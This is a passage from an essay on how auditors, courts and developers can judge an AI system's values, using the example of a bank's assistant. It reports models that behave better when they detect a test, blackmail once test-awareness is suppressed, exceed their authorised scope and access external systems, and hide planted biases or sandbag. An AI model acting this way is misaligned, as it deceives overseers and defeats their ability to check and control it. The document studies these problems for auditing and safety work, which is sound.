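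The experiment did not allow interventions, because changing the model's activations would come close to running the test whose outcome the predictor had to guess. The results therefore count against drawing causal conclusions from readings alone, but not against the interventions an auditor would use to meet the mechanistic standard. They also show how far the auditor can get by editing prompts, in investigations that cost about one to two dollars each.

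Results on model organisms also depend on how researchers trained the models. In *Pando*, training the models to output a single word had damaged some of their other abilities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most at revealing the hidden rule in the models that regained the most general ability. They also built 163 medical models that were biased by a patient's race, sex or age. All three internal tools they tried helped an auditing agent find the racial bias, but one made it worse at finding the age bias. The links between a model's ability and what the lenses reveal are correlations, and they don't all point the same way. Among the models biased by sex, the Jacobian lens revealed less in those with better conversational ability.

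An auditor who wants to use an internal tool on the bank's assistant should therefore first try it on several models deliberately trained, in different ways, to favour the bank's products, and give a black-box method the same time and money. If the internal tool finds nothing that the black-box method misses, it may still be useful for generating hypotheses. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in Russian, its activations suggested that it had taken the users for Russian speakers. That led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers into English. Karvonen and colleagues think the behaviour alone might have suggested the same cause.

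### Character traits and signs of being tested

A common way to look for a trait is to compare activations from contrasting prompts. For honesty, an auditor might collect honest and dishonest answers from the model, then subtract the average activation for the dishonest answers from the average for the honest ones to get a direction. She can monitor the trait by measuring how far new activations point along this direction, or steer the model by adding a multiple of it to the activations. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed using such directions, which they called persona vectors, to monitor and control character traits.

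A direction that changes behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal the model's own traits. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigating agent answers from models steered towards honesty, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to bad behaviour they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Steering the bank's assistant towards honesty might similarly produce a confession that it favours the bank, just because confessions are common in honest-sounding text. The auditor should apply the same steering to a model she knows to be impartial and see whether it confesses too.

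The same kind of intervention could help with evaluation awareness. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in lens readings during safety tests. When they removed these representations, the model could show harmful tendencies it had not shown before. This shows that an internal sign of being tested can change what the model does, which goes beyond what we learn by asking a model whether a transcript looks like a test.

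Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations mentioned evaluation more often on test transcripts than on real use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. They conclude that the method can detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested. But the pattern would look much the same if the explanations merely reflected that a text resembles a test, whether or not this affects the model's decisions. Only an intervention can distinguish these possibilities. Developers face this problem in the system cards they publish about new models. Karvonen and colleagues note that in its cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used internal tools on matters with no known right answer, including unspoken awareness of being tested, and mostly hedged about how far to trust the results.

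For the bank, the auditor might run 3,000 tests normally and another 3,000 with the signs of testing suppressed. Suppose the assistant fails three tests in the first set and 15 in the second. If suppression made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. She also needs a third set in which she suppresses something unrelated but equally prominent, because damaging a model can also make it give bad advice. If that set has about three failures, she has good reason to think the assistant behaves better when it detects a test. If it has about 15, she has learned only that interfering with the assistant in this way makes it fail more often.

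### When an explanation fits but may not be right

Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025 that several different explanations can fit the same network, so even if all of an auditor's interventions succeed, her explanation may not be the only one. An assistant might, for example, calculate the customer's gain in two separate parts of its network, either of which is enough to produce the right recommendation. One auditor could find the first and another the second, and each would have a mechanism that accounts for the behaviour. If either auditor removes the mechanism she found, the other one still produces the recommendation, and she may wrongly conclude that hers played no part.

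An auditor rarely needs a unique explanation, though. If the recommendation depends on the customer's gain and not on the bank's margin in every explanation that passes her tests, the value claim holds whichever explanation is correct. She needs to choose between explanations only if they differ on something the claim covers, such as what happens when the margin is very large. In that case, she can design an intervention to test the difference.

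Causal abstraction, the idea behind interchange interventions, has a deeper problem. It treats a simple explanation, such as "work out G, then recommend the better account", as correct if every change to a variable in the explanation corresponds to a change inside the network with the same effect. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues argued that this requirement rules nothing out unless there are limits on how variables are matched to activations. Suppose the activations still contain the whole conversation. Then some function, perhaps an extremely complicated one, can extract G from them even if the model never works G out. To "set" G to a new value, the auditor's method could swap in the activations from another conversation where G has that value and the assistant gives the predicted answer. Interchange-intervention accuracy would be 100%, but only because the matching function computed G and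 chose activations that produce the predicted answer.

The usual remedy is to restrict the match in advance, for instance to a single direction in the activations. This restriction can instead miss G if the model stores it in a form that no single direction captures. The auditor can check the method by applying it where it ought to fail. If it also "finds" G in a network with random weights, or finds a variable she made up, its success on the assistant means little. She should also fit the match on one set of conversations and measure its accuracy on another, because a sufficiently flexible function can memorise the first.

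A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on how often it would find something that was there. Suppose one assistant in ten has a hidden preference for its owner's products, and an audit detects 58% of such preferences, the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, with no false alarms. About 4.5% of the assistants that pass will still have the preference. On the hardest quarter of the models in *AuditBench*, the tools averaged 22%. At that rate, about 8% of the assistants that pass would have the preference, only slightly below the 10% before the audit. Repeating the search helps only if the new attempt could find what the old one missed. Real hidden preferences may be harder to find than planted ones, as the results of Karvonen and colleagues suggest, or easier if nobody has trained the model to hide them.

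### Written reasoning

Auditors still have reason to search the activations when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many models do. The written reasoning influences the answer, because the model takes the text so far as input when it produces each word. But the computation that chooses each word takes place in the activations, and the text can leave out a consideration that affected the answer or include one that didn't. Auditors therefore have to test the written reasoning as they would any other evidence about the computation.

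In the medical models that Wang and colleagues built, written reasoning was often good evidence of the planted bias. They had trained the models only on which answer to give, not on how to reason. The more often a model's reasoning mentioned the bias, the better an auditor without access to the model's internals did at finding it, with a correlation of 0.79. In *Pando*, by contrast, when the models had learned false explanations, investigators who read those explanations did slightly worse than those who saw only the decisions.

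In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote before answering 200 moral dilemmas with the justifications they gave afterwards. They sorted both by type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule. In every model they could compare, the type of argument differed in at least 20% of the dilemmas. This doesn't prove that either text was misleading, because people also give different good reasons for one decision, and a single AI judge did the sorting. But an auditor who reads only the justification can't assume that the model used the same argument to reach its answer.

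The auditor often can't read the reasoning at all. Henselmans and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.4 out of this comparison because OpenAI supplied its reasoning in encrypted form. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro they had only summaries, and other researchers have found that such summaries can misrepresent the reasoning. If the bank's supplier provides only a summary, the auditor should say so in her report.

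Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that two small models could draw on private knowledge of their own workings to predict their own behaviour. They trained each model to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change its behaviour, then trained it on the same kind of data about the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

The auditor can test a reason in the assistant's written reasoning by deleting it and letting the assistant continue from there. An unchanged recommendation is weaker evidence that the reason didn't matter than it would be if she had deleted the reason from the question, because the assistant may have registered the same point before writing it down. With white-box access, she can also leave the conversation unchanged and reduce the internal quantity that represents the bank's margin. Suppose the assistant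 originally recommended the 2.5% account and wrote that the customer may need her money quickly. If it writes the same sentence after this change but recommends the 4% account, the margin influenced its original choice and the written reasoning didn't reveal it.

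## What legal purposes require

Hardly any legal rules depend on what a machine values. A claimant usually has to prove an effect, the reason someone was treated a certain way, a person's intention or a breach of a duty of care, and each requires different evidence. A customer who sues the bank may therefore not need an auditor's finding that the bank's margin changed one of the assistant's recommendations without appearing in its written reasoning.

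| What someone has to prove | Example | Most useful evidence | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An effect | The system selects women less often than men | Records of outcomes | Behavioural, or dispositional for future applicants |
| A reason for treatment | The system would have selected this applicant if she were a man | Matched pairs | Dispositional, occasionally with mechanistic evidence |
| A person's intention | Managers meant the assistant to favour the 2.5% account | Instructions, emails, training records | None of the three, because the claim is about people |
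| A breach of a duty of care | The bank should have foreseen the bad advice and prevented it | Failure rates, earlier warnings, the cost of precautions | Dispositional |

Discrimination law has the most detailed rules about effects and reasons, so suppose the bank also uses an AI system to choose which job applicants to interview.

### Effects

In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), an employer required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants far more often than white ones, and the company hadn't shown that they measured ability to do the work. The US Supreme Court held that such exclusion is illegal whatever the employer intended. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the theory of disparate impact to this case. In 1991 Congress wrote the theory into Title VII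 of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination.

A disparate-impact claim has up to three stages (National Law Review, *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding*, 2026). The claimant identifies a particular practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

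EU law has a similar rule against indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, an apparently neutral practice is unlawful if it would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Other directives apply much the same test to sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The test covers what a practice "would" do, so an auditor's results may count as evidence before the system has rejected many people.

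A common measure of the disparity is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent auditor to calculate this ratio for automated hiring tools by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Employers may use a tool only if it has had such an audit within the past year and they have published a summary of the results. For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

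Suppose the bank's system selects 120 of 400 women and 180 of 400 men for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 45%, a ratio of 0.67. Under the four-fifths guideline, federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But the ratio does not account for sample size. If the system selected six of 20 women and nine of 20 men, the ratio would still be 0.67, but a random draw would produce a gap at least that wide about half the time. With 400 of each, it would do so less than once in 10,000 draws.

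The ratio doesn't show why the system selected fewer women. The system might mark applicants down for being women, or it might penalise gaps in employment, which are more common among people who have cared for children. Or it might look for a licence that the job requires and that fewer of the women hold. Any of these could produce rates of 30% and 45%. Marking women down is disparate treatment. The bank would have to justify a penalty for employment gaps, and it could probably justify insisting on the licence.

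A perfect ratio can hide unequal treatment too. Suppose 60% of female applicants and 40% of male applicants are qualified. If the system selects half of the qualified women and three-quarters of the qualified men, it selects 30% of each group and the ratio is 1. US courts don't accept a balanced total as a complete defence. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a claim against a promotion test that excluded a disproportionate share of Black candidates, even though the employer's final promotions did not disadvantage them.

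Outcome records are enough to establish a past disparity, so this is the one legal question that the behavioural standard fully answers. To identify the practice responsible, the auditor can rerun the same applications with the employment gaps filled in, without access to the model's internals. If the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.92, she has found a likely cause. She may also have found a less discriminatory alternative, provided that the altered system predicts job performance equally well. Title VII also makes some allowance for opaque systems by letting a claimant challenge a whole decision process as one practice after showing that its elements can't be separated for analysis.

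The federal government, however, has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines are unconstitutional insofar as they allow liability for effects alone. The office describes disparate impact as properly "an evidentiary mechanism to smoke out intentional discrimination" (quoted in Religion Clause, *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional*, 2026). The Transportation and Labor departments then removed disparate impact from their rules for federally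 funded programmes, according to Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026).

The four-fifths guideline, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, may also soon lose its federal basis. On 16 October 2026 the EEOC submitted a final rule for White House review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version of the Guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The agency planned to finish the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027. Existing obligations generally remain until then. On 28 October its commissioners voted 2–1 to rescind guidance on applicants' criminal records. Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) calls the rescission the latest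 step in a retreat from disparate-impact enforcement.

Title VII remains in force, because the Justice Department's opinion is neither a statute nor a court decision. National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026) expects the EEOC to keep declining disparate-impact charges over criminal records and to issue letters that let claimants sue on their own. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion has complicated employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Stopping the tests would be risky for the bank, because private and state claims remain possible and federal agencies now use the same statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. A ratio of 0.67 that the bank can't explain could count against it under either theory.

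### Reasons for treatment

Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court described the usual causal test, which is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. If the employer would have decided differently had the applicant been a man, her sex was a cause of the decision, even if there were other causes. A court can only imagine this change when a human manager made the decision, but an auditor can make the change and rerun an AI system to see whether its decision differs.

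The auditor submits 1,000 applications twice, once with details indicating that the applicant is a woman and once with details indicating a man. The decision is the same in 940 pairs. In 48 pairs only the man's version gets an interview, and in 12 only the woman's does. If sex made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 trials. An impact ratio can't provide this evidence about the system's reasons, and the auditor could find the same pattern in a system whose ratio is 1. She can also rerun an individual claimant's application, as long as the bank has kept the version of the system that rejected it.

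Under EU law, a claim of direct discrimination depends on how an employer treats someone compared with how it treats, or would treat, another person in a comparable situation. Matched pairs provide that comparison, and the claimant doesn't have to prove a discriminatory motive.

Under Title VII, a claimant can also succeed by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. In that case, the remedies are limited. Comparing only the final decisions in each pair can miss this kind of discrimination. Suppose the system deducts four points from women's scores and selects everyone who scores at least 60. A woman who scores 46 instead of 50 would be rejected with or without the deduction. If the system reports its scores, the auditor can see the deduction without examining the model's internals.

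Finding an internal representation of sex would add little alone, because the system may not use it. Intervening on that representation is more informative, particularly when the system relies on a proxy. In 2018, for example, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

Suppose the bank's system gives lower scores to applicants who mention netball. It might do so because netball suggests that the applicant is a woman, or because earlier recruits with sporting hobbies tended to leave. The auditor could suppress the system's internal representation of sex and check whether the penalty disappears. She could also add netball to applications that clearly come from men, which requires no access to the system's internals. The internal test is most useful when the signs of sex are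 spread throughout an applicant's writing and no edit can remove them all.

A US court would still have to decide whose intention the evidence reveals. The bank may have bought the system without knowing that it marks women down. An unexplained disparity can be circumstantial evidence of intent, and continuing to use the system after reading the auditor's report would be stronger evidence. It is harder to say what a court should do if nobody at the bank or its supplier knew.

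### When nobody intended the result

Many legal rules depend on a mental state. To win a defamation case, for example, a US public figure must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a program has no mental states and its owner didn't know what it would write, the law may hold nobody liable. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two ways to close this gap. First, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, those who design, maintain and deploy an AI program would have to act reasonably, even where a person would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely.

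Where the law already sets a higher standard, that standard would also apply to AI. A company that uses AI as a fiduciary, someone legally required to put a client's interests first, would owe its clients the highest care. Ayres and Balkin's general principle is that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law looks at people's actual mental states mainly to protect human freedom. People who fear liability for innocent mistakes may keep quiet, while a program has no liberty to protect and no fear of being sued. One objection is that developers do fear being sued, and may make their models refuse lawful questions about public figures. They reply that the law doesn't excuse a malicious speaker just because listeners wanted to hear the speech. That is true, but the rule for public figures also protects honest mistakes for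 the sake of public debate, and readers could lose that benefit if developers became too cautious.

For defamation, they compare a language model to a defectively designed product rather than to a careless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training data carefully, test for risks, filter harmful outputs and update the system as problems appear. A warning to users would not excuse a bad design. One company may train the underlying model, another adapt it and a third offer it to the public, and each company's duty would depend on its role. An auditor who has tested only the bank's finished assistant could establish that customers get bad advice, but not which company should have prevented it.

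On this approach, a customer who received bad advice wouldn't have to show that anything inside the assistant represents the bank's profit. She would have to show that the bank failed to take proper care. US courts sometimes express this with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Take the assistant that misadvises 70 bereaved customers a day. If each loses £150, the expected loss is £10,500 a day, or about £3.8 million a year. A filter that prevented most of this for £200,000 a year would be well worth its cost. Real cases are less tidy, and courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so customers might have to rely on contract or consumer law. But the calculation needs a failure rate for a defined group of customers,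 which is what an audit under the dispositional standard provides.

The harm must also be foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* contends that excusing a developer because nobody could have predicted the obscure chain of events inside the model misallocates responsibility. The bank can foresee that an assistant might give grieving customers poor advice, even if the bank doesn't know which computation would cause it. Once an auditor has reported the problem, the bank can hardly call it unforeseeable.

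Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, disagree with Ayres and Balkin about intention. They argue that legal intent has never been a simple report on someone's inner state. In Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), a man claimed that he had signed a contract to sell his farm as a joke, but the court enforced it because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed a real sale. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would therefore let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, depending on five factors:

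- how far the system acts on its own initiative;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky the setting is, and how vulnerable its users are.

The two proposals differ less in practice than the disagreement suggests. Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to programs where necessary, and both proposals leave people and companies liable. Gervais and Nay themselves describe a case that didn't rely on machine intentions. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a wrongful-death suit over a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let claims proceed because of the company's design choices and the foreseeable risk that users would become emotionally dependent. The court didn't treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. This early ruling decided only whether the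 case could continue, not whether anyone was liable.

Their five factors do change what an auditor might measure. Gervais and Nay report that AI agents never drifted from their objective in 50 trials in which one approach after another failed. That result is compatible with a drift rate of up to about 6%. The trials also tested persistence with a task, which doesn't show whose interest an agent would favour if two conflicted.

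They suggest that courts may draw adverse inferences when a defendant controls a system's deployment but can't explain what it did. This would matter more to the bank, and would give it a good reason to keep logs and negotiate with its supplier for better access. However, even researchers with full access can explain only some of what large models do. If courts drew the inference whenever an explanation was incomplete, almost any company using such a model would lose, and the rule would be close to strict liability. It would be fairer to draw the inference when the bank failed to keep the records or run the tests that a careful bank would have.

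### A US rule on politically neutral models

One US policy combines a requirement about outputs with one about people's intentions. In July 2025, Executive Order 14319 set two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, sets out how agencies must write these principles into contracts.

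Under the neutrality principle, models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers also "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Either requirement could be breached without the other. A model might unintentionally favour one party because its training text did, or its developer might try to slant it and fail, leaving the outputs neutral.

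Black-box tests can show whether the outputs are neutral. In a prompt-pair test, the auditor might request a speech defending one party's tax plan and then one defending the other's, and compare the refusals, warnings and quality of argument. The result supports a claim about the topics and wordings she sampled. But the truth-seeking principle requires accuracy, so if one party's claim about unemployment is true and the other's is false, the model should treat them differently. The auditor therefore needs a separate factual check for such claims.

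Evidence of intention has to come from people and records. The most useful records would be the guidelines for staff who rated the model's answers in training, the reasons for including or excluding data, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and internal messages about these. Biased outputs are only circumstantial evidence. An auditor with access to the weights might find a bias that her tests had missed, but she would still need records to show that someone put it there deliberately.

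M-26-04 advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This does little to hinder an inquiry into intention, but it matters more for assessing neutrality, because without internal access an agency has fewer ways to find a bias that appears only in rare circumstances or when the model doesn't detect a test.

Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that breach the principles. These are unlikely to reveal what a developer intended. Agencies may also request system prompts, information about training, details of content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulation. That material bears much more directly on intention, but a reseller may not have it, and M-26-04 acknowledges that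 the original developer may not cooperate.

The rule on intentional encoding works partly as a rule against concealment, because it exempts judgments that users can readily see. A developer that deliberately gave its model partisan instructions and displayed them prominently might not breach that rule, though its model could still fail the requirement of neutral outputs.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an 8 May letter to its contracting officers, shows how one department applied the memorandum. Under its standard contract clause, an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior". This requirement is dispositional because "systematically" allows for isolated lapses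 and "default" excludes answers to users who request a particular perspective. But the clause doesn't specify how large or frequent a bias must be to breach it, so the department and the contractor could interpret the same test results differently.

The contractor must test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and must confirm each year that the system still complies. It must also give notice of changes likely to affect neutrality. If it breaches the clause and doesn't correct the problem, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions of the system or seek to terminate the contract. On request, the contractor must describe the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour, but the clause doesn't require it to provide the model's weights. The policy does not currently cover the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations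 run most of the department's national laboratories.

The letter's definitions repeat the rule that developers must not intentionally encode judgments, but the clause itself requires that the system's default responses "not intentionally embed partisan framing". Because a response can't intend anything, a court would have to read the phrase as referring to the contractor's intention or, as Ayres and Balkin suggest, ascribe an intention to the system.

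### What the EU Code requires

European rules for the most advanced models come closer to addressing a model's values. The *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk can follow it voluntarily to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The drafters expected these obligations to apply to between five and 15 companies. The chapter covers models, not the products that other companies build with them, so it would not cover the bank's assistant even if it covered the underlying model.

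The chapter's list of propensities includes misalignment with human values, discriminatory bias, resistance to having its goals modified, and "lawlessness". A model is lawless in this sense if it acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in a similar position would have, or to other people's legally protected interests. This is an objective test like the ones Ayres and Balkin favour, and an auditor can apply it without deciding whether the model intended anything. The test would also suit the proposal in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. Many of those laws forbid doing something knowingly, and an agent can follow them only if its designers decide what knowledge means for an agent.

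Providers who sign the code commit to evaluating propensities as well as capabilities. They can use question sets, realistic tasks, adversarial testing, simulations and model organisms, and must include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. The evaluations must be reproducible, valid beyond the test setting and matched to the model's expected use, including its tools. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives the evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming. These requirements address several weaknesses of simple questionnaires.

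Evaluation teams must have adequate access, including "as appropriate" to activations, gradients (measures of how small internal changes would affect the output) and written reasoning. They must also be able to test the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Providers must also give independent outside evaluators adequate access, but a provider can do without them if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. This is far more access than M-26-04 encourages agencies to obtain. A provider and an evaluator could still disagree about whether activations are "appropriate" for a particular test.

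Once a model is released, the chapter requires that outside evaluators get free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning and the least restricted version. It does not mention access to activations at this stage, so outsiders investigating a released model may only be able to gather evidence for the behavioural and dispositional standards.

Providers must describe a model's propensities in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the principles they intend the model to follow and how it should prioritize those principles when they conflict. An auditor could compare the intended priorities with the observed ones. However, no particular propensity automatically blocks a model's release. Providers must define their risk levels in terms of capabilities and "may additionally incorporate" propensities, but they must consider the evidence they have gathered when deciding whether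 a risk is acceptable.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code remains voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show that it complies in some other adequate way. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A model's strong hidden preference for its maker's products would concern the Commission under these rules only if it contributed to a systemic risk.

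### State laws in Illinois and California

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in recruitment, promotion and similar decisions if this has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for such groups and requires them to notify workers that they use AI for these purposes. A claimant doesn't need to establish what the model values or what the employer intended, so outcome records are the obvious evidence to examine first. This protection does not depend on the federal government's view of disparate impact.

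California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias relevant evidence in a discrimination case. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. A bank that ran the matched-pair tests and ignored the results might be worse off than one that used them to fix the system.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, mainly regulates developers' procedures. Developers of the largest models must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The framework must cover how they use outside evaluators. Someone checking compliance would compare the developer's conduct with its own framework. A developer could pass that check even if its model recommended the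 developer's products in every shopping conversation, because such a bias would not normally create a catastrophic risk.

The act comes closest to addressing a model's own tendencies in its incident-reporting rules. Developers must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers could establish the deception from logs of the model's actions, and would have to report it without first determining whether a stable goal caused it.

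## What safety decisions require

Someone making a safety decision has to act before anyone knows what the system will do, whereas courts usually deal with harm that has already happened. The evidence needed depends on the decision. A developer might be deciding whether to release a model, or whether to continue training it. A bank might be deciding whether its assistant, which so far only gives advice, should open accounts and move money without asking. Bad advice does no damage if the customer ignores it, but a bad transfer would take effect before the customer saw it. Further training mainly endangers the developer's own systems and anything the model can reach from them.

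### Three ways to argue that a system is safe

Engineers in safety-critical industries set out their reasons for safety decisions in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the argument applies to a given context, a sound safety case for an assistant that gives advice doesn't cover an assistant that moves money.

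In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that a developer could use in a safety case for advanced AI. The simplest is that the system can't do serious harm even if it tries, which the bank can say as long as its assistant has no tool for moving money. A control argument accepts that the system could do harm but holds that outside safeguards would stop it, for instance because an employee approves every transfer. An argument from trustworthiness holds that the system wouldn't make a harmful transfer even if it could and nobody would stop it. (Clymer and colleagues also considered deferring to AI advisers, which mostly shifts the question of trust to the advisers.)

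Only the argument from trustworthiness needs a finding about values. To support a control argument, the bank can have testers play a malicious assistant and see whether any bad transfer gets through. The result holds whatever the real assistant values. The argument from inability comes closer to needing such a finding, because a system that wanted to look harmless could deliberately do badly in a test of its abilities. But the auditor can try harder to draw the ability out, for example by training the model on the task, without knowing what the model wants.

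The bank will be tempted to trust the assistant as the alternatives become less convenient. An assistant with more tools can do more harm, and an employee who must approve 4,000 transfers a day will soon stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines all three arguments. Its section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) contains a chain of eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed. It also argues that safeguards such as monitoring, code review and sandboxes (isolated computing environments) would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some contexts. If a model did have the pervasive kind, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm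 would be averted. The case for safety therefore depends heavily on the claim that the models are trustworthy.

A developer can also respond to a failure just by tightening its controls on the model. In August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI could make all these changes without finding out what the model valued.

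### Stopping takes less evidence than clearing

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI could make that decision without knowing why the model had behaved this way. It might have had a hidden objective, misread its instructions or been careless about limits, but in each case it wasn't ready for work that requires staying within those limits.

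If the model had stayed within its scope in every test, OpenAI would have learned much less. The sampling bound would still have allowed some failures, and the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an older test scenario, suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of being tested raised its rate of blackmail from 0% to about 7%. The original 0% therefore depended partly on the model's ability to recognise a test.

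Releasing a dangerous model is also a worse mistake than holding back a safe one. A developer that holds back a safe model loses some months of revenue, and its customers lose the use of the model, but the developer can release it later. It may not be able to undo what a dangerous model does after release. This is a reason to tolerate some false alarms, though not to act on every flagged transcript. The auditor should first check whether the judge read the transcript correctly, whether the test software worked, and whether the scenario was so artificial that the model treated it as a game.

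Anthropic's recent risk ratings responded more to bad evidence than to good. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which Anthropic's models had misbehaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later Claude Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's main alignment test, but the rating stayed at "low". That seems right if the incidents revealed something the tests had been missing, because better scores on such tests can't show that they no longer miss it.

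The rating was still "low" in November for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with it but calls such marginal assessments "a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call. He thinks most of these calls are good. However, an outsider can't check such a judgement unless the company states in advance what result would change it.

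### What two clean tests are worth

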